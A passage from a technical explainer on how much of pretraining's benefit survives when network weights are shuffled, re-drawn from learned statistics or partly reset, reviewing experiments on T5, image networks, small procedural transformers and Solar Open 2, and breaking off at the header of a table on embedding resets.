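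$$W_{\text{shuffled}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2\\-3&2\\2&-3\\3&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

After this shuffle, every neuron responds mostly to the difference. In a large matrix, shuffling also preserves any rare, very large weights, which a normal distribution with the same spread would almost never produce.

The third test keeps the covariance between the weights that belong to the same neuron:

$$\Sigma_w=\tfrac14W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}6.5&6\\6&6.5\end{pmatrix}$$

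Rows drawn from a normal distribution with this covariance are new, but their variance along the sum of the inputs is 25 times their variance along the difference (12.5 versus 0.5). Most of the new neurons therefore respond to the sum, as the old ones did.

| Test | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Re-draw with the learned mean and variance | Average and spread of each matrix | Individual values and their arrangement |
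| Shuffle | Every value in the matrix | The arrangement |
| Re-draw with the learned covariance | Which input directions the neurons favour, and how strongly | Individual neurons and their fit with the next layer |

The opposite control keeps the arrangement of the weights but rescales each layer to its original overall size. If the benefit remains after rescaling, it can't come simply from the weights having grown during the first phase.

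### Early tests on images

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues ran a version of the first test in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). They drew starting weights from the histograms of pretrained layers, and the resulting networks did clearly worse than networks that kept the pretrained weights.

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) revived the scale hypothesis for medical images. The researchers pretrained networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on about 200,000 photographs of retinas. They scored each network by the chance that it would rank a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. Pretraining raised a ResNet-50's score from 96.4% to 96.7% and did not change the smallest network's score of 95.8%, so there was very little final gain for reused features to explain. Pretraining also sped up learning, but reusing only the scale of the pretrained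 weights, without the features, could produce a large part of that kind of speedup.

They also found that the first layer of the ResNet-50 changed little during the second phase even when it started from random weights. A first layer that still resembles the pretrained one may therefore have stayed that way because the network could learn the new task without changing it, so the resemblance doesn't show that the pretrained layer was useful.

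With 200,000 images, a network can probably learn whatever features it needs from the second phase alone. *Targeted transfer learning to improve performance in small medical physics datasets* (2019) makes this objection and repeats the test on small datasets. Ordinary pretraining clearly beat re-drawing the weights with the learned mean and standard deviation (p = 4.6 × 10⁻⁷), and the re-draw did not significantly beat the default random weights. When Raghu and colleagues cut their own data to 5,000 images, pretraining raised the ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%, but a smaller network only from 93.6% to 93.9%, so the amount of data matters less for a network of a suitable size.

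*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) compares networks that start from pretrained weights, from weights that keep only the pretrained weights' statistics, and from random weights. Pretraining helped more when there was less second-phase data, when the images were closer to ImageNet, and when the architecture built in fewer assumptions about images, as vision transformers do. Every network reused pretrained features on the dataset most similar to ImageNet. In some other comparisons, most of the benefit came from the statistics.

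### A language model that keeps only the spread of its weights

Wu, Li and Liang (2022) provide the best evidence for the scale hypothesis in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*. They first trained T5-Small, a language model with 60 million parameters, on artificial tasks with meaningless tokens. In the Set task, the model copies a sequence but leaves out repeated tokens, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". They then fine-tuned the model on six practical tasks.

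For the reset, they replaced each weight matrix in the Set-trained model with a random one that had the same mean and standard deviation. The last column gives the share of the gain that remained after the reset, calculated from their averages.

| Second-phase task | Random start | Re-drawn weights | Intact donor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles | 18.9 | 29.4 | 32.8 | 76% |
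| Turning spoken-style requests into formal commands | 38.6 | 67.3 | 71.7 | 87% |
| Turning questions into database queries | 25.8 | 63.0 | 73.6 | 78% |
| Reading comprehension | 16.0 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 47% |
| Translating Java code into C# | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 67% |
| Predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction | 39.0 | 38.7 | 40.5 | −20% |

The last two percentages mean little, because the donor's advantage was less than two points and the re-drawn figures come from single runs. On the other four tasks the donor's advantage was large, and random weights with the right spread kept from about half to nearly nine tenths of it. Results varied most on reading comprehension, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points across five re-drawn models.

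Wu and colleagues report that the re-drawn weights recovered more than 70% of the benefit of *synthetic* pretraining on the first two tasks in the table, and 39% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining on natural language, averaged over all six tasks. An unsuitable learning rate for the random start is unlikely to explain these gains, because the researchers chose the learning rate that worked best from random weights for each task.

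They then simplified the statistics further. Re-drawing the weights with mean zero and the learned spread worked about as well as using the learned means too. The differences between layers also mattered little. Using one spread for all query matrices, one for all key matrices and so on kept at least 87% of the re-drawn model's benefit on the first two tasks.

A single spread for the whole model was much less reliable. Across the six combinations of three first-phase tasks and two second-phase tasks, it helped substantially in two and did worse than a random start in two others. Wu and colleagues' description of it as giving almost no improvement is therefore a little too simple. The consistent benefit came from the relative sizes of different kinds of weights.

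Much of this benefit came from the learned gains that T5 applies before each attention layer. T5 rescales the activations to a standard size, then multiplies them by these gains, which start at 1. After synthetic pretraining, the average gain was below 0.4 in most layers. Copying only these averages into an otherwise randomly initialized model helped, while copying only the spread of the attention matrices or of the MLP matrices did not.

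The researchers then skipped the first phase. They set every gain before an attention layer to 0.2 by hand and left everything else at its random default. The summarisation score rose from 18.9 to 28.2, nearly as high as with all the re-drawn statistics. Formal commands rose from 38.6 to 56.4 and reading comprehension from 16.0 to 28.2. Database queries rose only from 25.8 to 30.6, far below the score of 63.0 with the full set of statistics. Lowering the gain to 0.05 reduced the formal commands score to 25.7.

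A plausible reason is that the gain scales both the queries and the keys, whose products determine how strongly one token attends to another. A gain of 0.2 makes those products 25 times smaller, so each head starts by spreading its attention widely instead of concentrating it on arbitrary tokens. The first phase therefore helped partly by correcting a poor default, as with the embeddings in the experiment by Stern and colleagues.

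Wu and colleagues point out that a richer set of statistics might close the remaining gap between the re-drawn model and the intact donor, so the gap doesn't prove that the model reused exact structure. An obvious candidate is the covariance of the weights, which a different line of research had already tested.

### What training on random labels leaves behind

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, pretrained image networks on images with random labels. A network can memorise such labels but can't learn anything from them about what the images show. In one example, they trained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. It learned the second set faster than a fresh network did, whether its labels were real or random.

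Training with the usual loss function tends to make weights larger, and this alone can change how fast a network learns. Maennel and colleagues rescaled each layer to its original overall size before the second phase, and the speed-up remained. With different settings, including 50 random classes instead of five, the first phase slowed later learning, even after the same rescaling. Weight size therefore cannot fully explain either effect.

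The ResNets were not rescaled, because it was unclear how to do so without changing their predictions. This weakens some of the evidence, because in one set of ImageNet experiments only the ResNets benefited from pretraining on random labels, and their advantage might have come from larger weights.

The proposed explanation concerns the covariance of the first layer's weights. It represents each input by its position along the principal components of the data, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. It assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the labels are random, and the initial weights have the same spread in every direction.

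Now reverse the sign of the first coordinate of every input, and of the matching weight in every neuron. The product of weights and inputs stays the same, so the network makes the same predictions and the same updates, except that its first weights have the opposite sign. The reversed inputs were exactly as likely as the original ones, and random labels fit either set equally well. A trained neuron with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ is therefore exactly as likely as one with weights $(-w_1,w_2)$, which gives

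$$\mathbb{E}[w_1w_2]=-\mathbb{E}[w_1w_2]=0.$$

The same argument works for any pair of coordinates, so the weights' components along the data's principal directions are uncorrelated. This means the covariance matrices of the weights and the data share an eigenbasis.

Fresh weights trivially satisfy this condition too, because they spread equally in all directions. Training changes how much they spread along each direction. In the experiments, the weights usually spread more along directions in which the data varied more, but less again along the directions with the most variation. Maennel and colleagues suggest that directions with more variation get larger updates, but that the few with the most variation would dominate everything else if their weights grew too much.

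The proof doesn't cover real labels, because reversing a coordinate would change which images belong with which label. The researchers nevertheless measured close alignment on CIFAR-10 with real labels, probably because a 3×3-pixel patch reveals little about the class of the whole image. They also say that the proof extends to the Adam optimiser, which seems doubtful because Adam scales each weight's update separately and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones.

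To test whether the covariance explains the faster learning, they trained a small network with one convolutional layer on random labels. They then replaced its filters with new ones drawn from a normal distribution with the learned covariance, and reinitialized all other weights. Averaged over 12 runs, the new filters gave the same speed-up as the original filters to within measurement error. The learning curve without rescaling was higher, so weight size also contributed. In this network, nearly all of the benefit that remained after rescaling came from the variances and covariances of the weights. But each 3×3 filter in this single layer has only 27 inputs, which leaves less room for complicated structure than a deep network has.

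The result is less complete with three convolutional layers. For these, Maennel and colleagues did no first-phase training. They computed the 16 leading principal components of the image patches and used them as the first layer's filters, then did the same with that layer's outputs to build the next. The table shows accuracy after 1,000 updates on real labels.

| First three layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
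|---|---|---|
| Fresh weights | 58% | 53% |
| Leading principal components | 68% | 59% |
| Components with the least variation | 47% | 44% |
| First phase on random labels | 78% | 57% |

The constructed filters did at least as well as the trained ones on test images, but on training images they gained 10 points over fresh weights, half as much as the trained filters gained. The trained layers therefore seem to contain something beyond second-order statistics that helps a network fit its training data, although it brought no benefit on new images.

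The two constructed networks have filters of the same size, so weight size can't explain why one did so much better than the other. Signal strength might explain it, because images vary little along the components in the weaker network, so its filters would pass on only very small differences. A good scale for the weights depends on the data they multiply.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) offers a possible reason why second-order statistics matter most at the start. The researchers replaced each class of CIFAR-10 with random images that had the same mean and covariance but no other structure. For about the first 50 updates, a ResNet-18 trained on these images classified real images as well as one trained on the real images, but then it fell behind. If early learning relies mainly on means and covariances,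 starting weights that suit the data's covariance should give a head start, and more complicated features would matter later. This support is only indirect, because the experiment concerns the statistics of images rather than of weights.

In both VGG16 examples, the first phase on random labels lowered the final test accuracy on real labels, even where it sped up learning. This fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that training on random labels didn't give pruned networks a better starting point.

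### When shuffling removes almost everything

*Procedural Pretraining* describes the clearest cases in which exact structure matters. Very small transformers, with two layers of four attention heads each, trained first on sequences from simple algorithms, such as balanced brackets, and then on one of four tasks. In the Haystack task, the network reads 30 pairs of markers and values, followed by one of the markers, and has to produce that marker's value.

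The researchers took the best donor for each task and either shuffled its weights within each layer or added random noise to them. These are the accuracies after the second phase, in per cent, with standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Starting weights | Haystack | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact donor | 98.9 ± 0.8 | 87.8 ± 4.2 | 90.1 ± 5.9 | 98.7 ± 0.3 |
| Shuffled | 17.2 ± 12.7 | 61.0 ± 9.1 | 82.9 ± 23.5 | 94.2 ± 4.2 |
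| Noise of 0.01 | 98.6 ± 1.7 | 77.6 ± 20.1 | 74.0 ± 21.0 | 96.0 ± 7.6 |
| Noise of 0.05 | 50.8 ± 30.5 | 62.1 ± 13.3 | 91.0 ± 15.7 | 71.9 ± 26.1 |
| Noise of 0.10 | 32.9 ± 6.1 | 56.4 ± 7.4 | 83.6 ± 21.5 | 37.9 ± 5.8 |
| Random start | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 59.1 ± 7.0 | 76.4 ± 23.2 | 82.7 ± 11.6 |

Shuffled weights kept about 7% of the donor's gain on Haystack and on addition, which could be chance in both cases. On sorting they kept about 72%. That result is about three standard errors better than a random start, so the gain is probably real. Results on reversed addition varied too much between seeds to support any conclusion. *Procedural Pretraining* concludes that rescaling cannot explain the benefits. This is well supported for Haystack and addition but too strong for sorting.

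The noise results are harder to interpret. On sorting, a donor with noise of 0.10 did far worse than a random start, and one with noise of 0.05 still did much worse than a fully shuffled network. If only the arrangement of the weights mattered, a partly preserved arrangement should have done at least as well as none. But noise also increases the spread of the weights, and a fixed amount would distort matrices with small weights most. Because noise damages both scale and structure, it is a poor way to separate their effects.

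The researchers also tested a different simple explanation, that the first phase just teaches attention heads to be selective. They measured selectivity by the entropy of a head's attention weights $p_i$:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

After training on a memory task and then on Haystack, five of the eight heads had an entropy near 0.8, equivalent to dividing attention equally among about two tokens. The other three had an entropy near 3, equivalent to about 20 tokens. Transferring only the three most selective heads preserved the benefit and sometimes increased it, while transferring the three least selective ones gave about the same result as a random start.

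But selectivity alone wasn't enough. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed three heads of a fresh network towards an entropy of 0.8, the network did much worse on Haystack than one with the pretrained heads. The penalty makes a head concentrate on a few tokens without indicating which ones, so the benefit presumably came from which tokens the pretrained heads attended to.

Not every first phase helped. When the researchers shuffled the first-phase *sequences* instead of the weights, accuracy was 10.3% on Haystack and 69.9% on sorting, both lower than from a random start. If the first phase helped only by moving the weights to a better scale, shuffled sequences should have worked too.

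### Why the answer depends on the task

To solve Haystack, a network has to find the earlier copy of a marker and then retrieve the value next to it, which requires several sets of weights to work together. Random weights are very unlikely to do this, whatever their spread, and the fresh networks were still at 11% after 10,000 updates. A donor that already has most of this mechanism has a very large advantage, and shuffling its weights destroys that advantage.

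Sorting looks more like a problem of training reliability. Fresh networks already averaged 83%, with large differences between seeds. The shuffled weights raised the average and reduced the standard deviation from 11.6 to 4.2 points, which is consistent with a better scale making bad runs rarer. This explanation is only an inference from the averages, since nobody tested which statistic was responsible.

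The quality of the default initialisation matters for the same reason. Scale can explain much of the benefit when the default is poor for the task, as it apparently was for T5 on summarisation and formal commands. If a network already starts at a good scale, the first phase is useful only if it provides something else.

The amount of second-phase data matters too, but not always in the same direction. In the summarisation task, a first phase on synthetic data raised T5-Small's score from 12.2 to 28.4 with 1,000 articles, but only from 35.1 to 37.6 with 100,000. In reading comprehension, the same kind of first phase raised the score from 0.8 to 3.7 with 1,000 examples, and from 17.2 to 50.4 with 87,000. The conclusion can also depend on whether an experiment measures speed or final accuracy, because a good weight scale may help a network reach the same result sooner.

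### History in the distribution

These experiments don't show what share of pretraining's benefit generally comes from scale, covariance or exact structure, because they use different networks and the three properties overlap. A covariance matrix includes the spread of the weights, and an intact donor network includes both. The evidence is strongest for scale in T5, for covariance in the first layer of a small image network, and for exact structure in retrieval and addition. None of these tests settles the question for large language models after ordinary pretraining on text.

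If a shuffled network reliably outperforms a randomly initialised one, its earlier training still has an effect. Shuffling destroys the learned arrangement of the weights but keeps their distribution, which earlier training determined and which differs from the baseline's. Shuffling the weights, or redrawing them with learned statistics, is therefore not a full reset. A full reset has to restore the distribution the weights had before any training and return the normalisation gains to their default values.

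Such statistics can preserve very little information from earlier training. For T5-Small, Wu and colleagues replaced 60 million learned values with a few hundred means and standard deviations. The preserved information also seems to be rather generic. When they repeated the re-draw with donors from three different synthetic tasks, the new models scored 28.7 to 29.4 on summarisation and 66.6 to 67.9 on formal commands. The intact donors differed more, scoring 30.2 to 33.2 and 68.6 to 73.7. On these two tasks, losing the arrangement of the weights removed most of the differences between first phases but left most of the benefit of having had one.

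## Which parts of a network hold the influence of earlier training?

In transformers, the attention layers often hold most of the influence of earlier training, but the location depends on the task the network is trained on next. Researchers look for this influence by resetting some layers and keeping the rest. Some parts of a network help only in combination with others, so the kept layers may have held something useful even if the benefit of earlier training disappears after the reset.

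### Specialised features and broken connections

Suppose a donor network has learned to add two inputs. Its lower layer computes $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_1-x_2$, and its upper layer outputs $h_1$. An experimenter replaces the lower layer with one that computes the same two quantities in the opposite order. The network now outputs the difference instead of the sum, because the upper layer still uses the first neuron and the sum has moved to the second. Random replacement weights cause a worse mismatch. The upper layer would then seem to hold nothing from earlier training, although it worked correctly with its original lower layer.

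Yosinski and colleagues separated this loss of co-adaptation from a second problem: a layer's features may be too specific to the first task. Their control network relearned its own 500 classes on top of its own frozen layers, so it could lose accuracy only through broken co-adaptation. They compared it with a network that learned the same classes on top of frozen layers from a donor trained on the other 500 ImageNet classes. Any additional loss in the second network had to come from features that suited the donor's classes better than the new ones.

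The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. With three to five frozen layers, most of the drop in performance came from broken co-adaptation, and with six or seven, most came from specialised features. Without the control, the poor results in the middle of the network would have seemed to show that the features there were already specific to the first task.

Transfer was harder between less similar tasks. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by about 8% when the researchers had split the classes at random, and by 25% when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones. Still, layers trained on the less similar task worked much better than frozen random layers, three or more of which reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

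When the copied layers could also be trained, the transfer networks did better than networks trained only on the second-phase classes, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% if they kept at least five layers. This advantage remained after 450,000 second-phase updates. Networks trained equally long on a single set of classes were still 1.4% worse on average, so longer training doesn't explain the advantage. A simple explanation is that the donor was trained on about 645,000 photographs that weren't in the baseline's training data. Keeping any number of layers from one to seven improved performance, so the experiment doesn't tie the benefit to a particular depth.

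### What a layer's starting values reveal

A trained layer's weights are its starting values plus everything that training has added:

$$\theta_d^T=\theta_d^0+\Delta_d.$$

Returning the layer to its starting values, $\theta_d^0$, removes only $\Delta_d$, the change made by training. Drawing new random values removes $\theta_d^0$ as well. The small digit network that Zhang and colleagues tested still worked when a layer above the first was returned to its starting values, but not when that layer was given new ones, so the rest of the network depended on the particular random numbers in $\theta_d^0$.

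Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights had moved during training and found no obvious relation between that distance and how well the network tolerated resetting the layer. Small movement therefore doesn't seem to explain why the network tolerated resetting those layers.

If re-drawing a layer's weights at random harms the donor network, the result can mislead anyone looking for the influence of the first training phase, because it may show only that the donor had adapted to its own initial weights. An experimenter who saved those weights can check by resetting the layer to them instead. If the donor still works, it did not need the layer's learned changes.

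In the 2022 journal version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues call a layer robust if resetting it hurts the network's performance little, and critical if resetting it hurts performance a lot. In plain convolutional networks, the critical layers were near the input. In ResNets, they were spread through the network, often where the image resolution changes. Even giving many of the other ResNet blocks new random weights did little harm, probably because each block adds its output to its input, so most of the signal can pass around a damaged block.

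Robustness also depended on network size and task difficulty. Returning a single block of a ResNet-152 to its starting values raised its error on CIFAR-10 from 8.5% to an average of 8.7%. For a smaller ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error rose from 34.7% to 38.5%. Wider layers were also more robust. These results suggest that not every layer has to learn when a large network is trained on an easy task.

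However, layers that could each be reset alone without much harm generally could not all be reset together. In a deeper network for recognizing digits, Zhang and colleagues could return any single layer above the first to its starting values, but returning all of them at once caused serious damage. Resetting every other layer worked much better, so about half the layers could be reset at the same time. A harmless reset is therefore weak evidence that a layer held nothing from earlier training, because the other layers may have compensated.

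These tests measure what a finished network depends on, because no training followed the reset. To find out which parts help in a second phase of training, an experimenter has to train the network after the reset.

### Early or late layers

*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* varies how many layers keep their pretrained weights. The researchers kept the weights from the input up to a chosen block and gave each later layer random weights with the same mean and variance as its pretrained ones. This preserved the later layers' scale whichever block they chose, so any drop in performance had to come from losing the arrangement of the weights.

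The table shows the two extremes, where either every layer keeps only its statistics or every layer keeps its weights. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Each dataset has its own score, and the best possible value is 1.

| Second-phase data | Network | Random start | Statistics only | All pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,662 retina photographs | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
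| 3,662 retina photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| 25,331 skin photographs | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| 25,331 skin photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| 327,680 images of lymph-node tissue | DeiT-S | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |
| 327,680 images of lymph-node tissue | ResNet-50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

Between these extremes, the two architectures behaved differently. Restoring the pretrained weights in DeiT-S's first few blocks improved it sharply, while restoring later blocks added little. In a separate test, its first five blocks did about as well as all twelve. On the smaller datasets, the ResNet-50 improved gradually with each restored block, so the benefit was spread through the network. On the largest datasets, restoring blocks barely changed its performance, because the pretrained weights had hardly any advantage over their statistics.

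The researchers' explanation is that a vision transformer has to learn that nearby patches belong together, whereas a convolutional network has this built in. The early layers of a pretrained transformer attend to both nearby and distant patches. When a transformer started with only the statistics of the pretrained weights, its early layers did not learn to attend locally, and even the largest medical datasets were apparently too small for them to learn it.

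The experiment always kept layers from the input upwards, so each added block received the input it had trained with. This makes the evidence that the transformer's later blocks contributed little more convincing than it would be if the layers before them had been random. The result shows only that these medical tasks gained little from what the later blocks learned on ImageNet, and those blocks may still have learned something about it.

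The researchers also used Zhang and colleagues' test after the second phase, resetting one layer at a time to its weights from the start of that phase. Fully pretrained networks had few critical layers, so most of their layers still worked with the weights from the first phase. In partly pretrained transformers, the critical layers were often at the boundary between learned and random weights. The second phase seems to have mainly repaired the connection there.

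### Attention layers or MLP layers

A transformer's attention and MLP layers alternate, so keeping only one type leaves every kept layer next to random ones. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, made this comparison with the very small transformers that *Procedural Pretraining* also covers. The first phase was a simple artificial task, such as copying a sequence, removing its repeated tokens, or tracking a stack of items as operations add and remove them. The second phase trained all the weights on a different task. These are average accuracies over ten seeds, in per cent:

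| First phase → second phase | Random start | Everything kept | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying → Haystack | 11.3 | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Stack → Haystack | 11.3 | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Removing repeats → Haystack | 11.3 | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Removing repeats → addition | 59.1 | 53.4 | 81.1 | 59.6 |
| Copying → sorting | 82.7 | 19.9 | 91.3 | 74.5 |
| Nested brackets → Haystack | 11.3 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
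| Nested brackets → addition | 59.1 | 87.8 | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| Nested brackets → sorting | 82.7 | 98.7 | 71.4 | 72.8 |

In the first five rows, keeping only the attention layers worked better than keeping everything. After training on the copying task, the difference on Haystack was 80 percentage points. The scale of the weights alone doesn't explain such results, because the attention-only transfer from the stack task lost nearly all its benefit on Haystack when the researchers shuffled its weights.

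Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers held something specific to the first task that interfered with the second. That is likely but not certain, because the embeddings also differed. The attention-only networks got new random embeddings, while the networks that kept everything started with the donor's average embedding for every token.

Testing only the separate parts of a donor network can wrongly suggest that it has no useful training to transfer, as the bracket donors show. After the first phase on brackets, the complete donor reached 98.3% on Haystack, but neither its attention layers nor its MLP layers alone were clearly better than a random start. On sorting, the complete donor was nearly perfect, but each part alone did worse than a random start.

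The transferred layers may have depended on the positional embeddings, the learned values that indicate each token's place in a sequence, rather than on the other type of layer. The complete bracket donor kept these embeddings, but both partial transfers lost them. Attention heads that find tokens by position would then have stopped working.

Transferring only the MLP layers did not clearly beat a random start in any of the 24 combinations of first and second training phase. Shinnick and colleagues credit the MLP layers on reversed addition, where transferring them usually worked better than transferring the attention layers, but none of the MLP-only averages on that task reached the random start's 76.4%.

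The MLP layers could still help when combined with suitable attention layers. The researchers combined the attention layers of the donor trained to remove repeats with the MLP layers of a donor trained on a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that changes by a fixed rule. On reversed addition, the attention layers alone reached 54.4%, the MLP layers alone 70.5%, and the combination 82.9%. The two sets of layers had never been trained together, so co-adaptation between them can't explain the improvement. The researchers did not try shuffled MLP layers in the same position, so a better weight scale might explain it.

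The location also depended on the second-phase task. In the larger models in *Procedural Pretraining*, transferring only the attention layers worked best for computer code without comments, and transferring only the MLP layers worked best for English. For code with comments and for mathematics problems written in words, keeping both usually worked best. On C4, a collection of web text, models that kept everything needed 55% as much text as the baseline to match it, while models that kept only the MLP layers needed 42%.

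It is unclear why MLP layers trained on meaningless symbols should help with English, though weight scale may be part of the reason. When Shinnick and colleagues tested small models on children's stories, those that started from random weights predicted 40.2% of the missing words, compared with 41.1% for shuffled donor weights and 41.6% for intact ones. Shuffling rearranges the weights without changing their sizes, and it kept more than half of the small gain.

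Attention layers were more important in a model that predicts the properties of molecules. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with about 44 million parameters on artificial sequences, and then on a dataset of about 4,000 molecules to predict how readily each one dissolves in fat. For donors trained on nested brackets, crossing brackets or reversed sequences, transferring only the attention layers worked at least as well as transferring both types of layer. For a donor trained to find shortest paths in graphs, neither type alone recovered the full benefit.

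Friedemann and colleagues also found that the length of the first phase affected which parts were worth keeping. With 128 types of nested bracket, keeping both the attention and MLP layers lowered the final prediction error by 7.7% after 500 first-phase updates, but raised it by 13.3% after 24,000. Keeping only the attention layers still helped after the longest bracket training. They suggest that the MLP layers had become too specialised, although the attention-only networks also had their normalisation layers reset, which may have contributed.

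### Query and key weights

*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) narrows the location further. In self-pretraining, a model first learns to fill in hidden parts of its inputs and then learns to label the same data. The models in this study read images one pixel at a time. In the second phase, they learned either to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes or to tell whether a path connects two points, a task called PathFinder.

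In models with several layers, the researchers kept different combinations of the self-pretrained weights. The input encoder turns each pixel into a list of numbers, and the normalisation layers rescale these lists. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Weights kept from the first phase | CIFAR-10 | PathFinder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| Attention | 53.2 | 68.6 |
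| Attention and normalisation | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Attention and encoder | 57.8 | 70.9 |
| Attention, normalisation and encoder | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| MLP, normalisation and encoder | 49.5 | 66.9 |
| All | 72.1 | 85.0 |

On CIFAR-10, keeping only the attention weights preserved about 13% of the gain. This small share may not reflect anything the weights had learned, because a model with no first training phase reached 53.5% accuracy when the researchers froze its attention weights at random values. Keeping the attention, encoder and normalisation weights together preserved 97% of the gain. Keeping the encoder and normalisation weights without the attention weights did not help, even with the MLP layers.

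Coser and colleagues explain this by how attention works. Query and key weights act on the output of earlier layers. If a reset changes that output, the same weights produce a different attention pattern, which changes the input to the next layer, and the errors can accumulate with depth.

One test of the explanation used single-layer models. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.6% without self-pretraining and 60.3% with all the self-pretrained weights. Keeping only the query and key weights gave 60.7%, and keeping all the others gave 50.2%. On PathFinder, the four figures in the same order were 67.2%, 70.5%, 70.4% and 67.9%. In these small models, the query and key weights were sufficient for the gain and necessary for most of it.

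The attention patterns showed that these weights had mainly learned to make each position attend to its neighbours. The researchers found the same pattern in an even simpler model, which they trained on artificial two-dimensional paths. In that model, the pattern remained when they set the input to zero and left only the signal that marks each position. This signal comes from a fixed formula, so a reset can't change it. If the image models rely on it in the same way, that would help explain why their query and key weights worked without the original encoder.

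The effect of self-pretrained weights still depended somewhat on which others were used with them. On CIFAR-10, adding the self-pretrained normalisation weights to the query and key weights lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 52.1%, while also adding the encoder raised it to 64%. The normalisation weights had presumably adapted to the old encoder and were harmful with a new one.

The paper also suggests why the second phase doesn't simply learn the same pattern from labels. Suppose that each of $L$ positions initially attends equally to all the others and itself, and that a small change in the weights multiplies the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ by $1+\alpha\Delta_{ij}$. The classifier uses only the average output over all positions, which is

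$$\frac1L\sum_{j}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_i\Delta_{ij}\right)x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the input at position $j$. If every position gains as much attention from some positions as it loses from others, the inner sum is zero and the average doesn't change. The labels then provide no gradient towards the new pattern. A preference for neighbours is close to such a change, except near the ends of the sequence. Filling in hidden inputs does provide a gradient, because the loss compares the output at each position with the input that belongs there.

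The proof assumes attention scores that don't depend on the input, so it identifies one obstacle but isn't a complete explanation. It fits the medical experiments, where transformers without pretrained early layers also failed to learn local attention. In both cases, the first phase of training mattered most in weights that the second phase trained poorly. Which weights hold the influence of the first phase therefore depends partly on the second.

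### Carrying over 2.3% of a large model

Engineers also use partial transfer to save computation. The Korean company Upstage trained a language model with 250 billion parameters and took 5.69 billion of them, about 2.3%, from its predecessor. According to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the new model kept the parts whose shape and function still matched:

- the token embeddings and the output layer;
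- the normalisation layers;
- all the query, key, value and output weights in a quarter of the attention layers;
- the query and output weights in the other attention layers, which use a new, cheaper form of attention;
- one MLP block per layer that processes every token.

Nearly all the remaining parameters are in specialised MLP blocks called experts. Each layer has 320 experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token. The old model had only 128 per layer, so Upstage started the new experts from random weights.

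Upstage tested the transfer on a model with 200 billion parameters, changing only the starting weights. The model with the old weights reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while the one that started from fully random weights needed 21.5 billion. Because 12.6 billion tokens is only about 0.1% of the 12 trillion used in full to pretrain Solar Open 2, the comparison doesn't show how much of this large early advantage remains at the end.

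It also can't show which of the old weights were responsible. About 2.4 billion of them are query and output weights in layers whose key and value weights started at random. If query weights depend on key weights as they did in the small models, these may have contributed much less than you'd expect from their number.

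## What survives when a language model's embeddings and output layer are reset?

A small language model first trained on ordinary text can keep an induction circuit, a mechanism for completing repeated sequences, even if engineers replace its embeddings, output layer and tokenizer. This circuit accounts for most of the early advantage that Fittschen and colleagues measured in such models. The advantage nearly disappears with enough training after the replacement, but the circuit's attention heads tend to stay where they formed during the original training.

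Earlier work had suggested that some of what the transformer body learns is general. *As Good as New* (2020) took the language model GPT-2, pretrained on English, and gave it new Dutch and Italian embeddings while keeping the body frozen. The small version predicted both languages reasonably well, so its body was at least partly independent of English. Chen and colleagues explain that this kind of transfer assumes the embeddings handle the words of one language and the body handles more general reasoning. However, successful transfer doesn't show what the body does.

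### Five kinds of first phase

Fittschen and colleagues used a transformer with 127 million parameters, 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. They trained donors on five kinds of data:

- English web text;
- German web text;
- Turkish web text;
- part-of-speech tags, which replace each word of the English text with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb;
- brackets of 64 types, where every open bracket has to close but brackets of different types may cross.

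Each donor trained on 1 million to 100 million words. The researchers then carried only the transformer body into the second phase, which always used 1 million to 100 million words of English text that no donor had seen. They added runs of 300 million words for the English and bracket donors.

Each phase had its own tokenizer, so even an English donor began the second phase with a new vocabulary. The researchers ran every combination with three seeds, which determined the random weights, the data order and the tokenizer. They chose the second-phase learning rates that worked best when training started from random weights, so any bias should favour the baseline.

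The table shows the percentage by which perplexity was lower than the baseline's for donors trained on 100 million words. The percentages come from averages over three seeds, and negative numbers mean the donor did worse than the baseline.

| First phase | 1M words of second phase | 3M | 10M | 30M | 100M | 300M |
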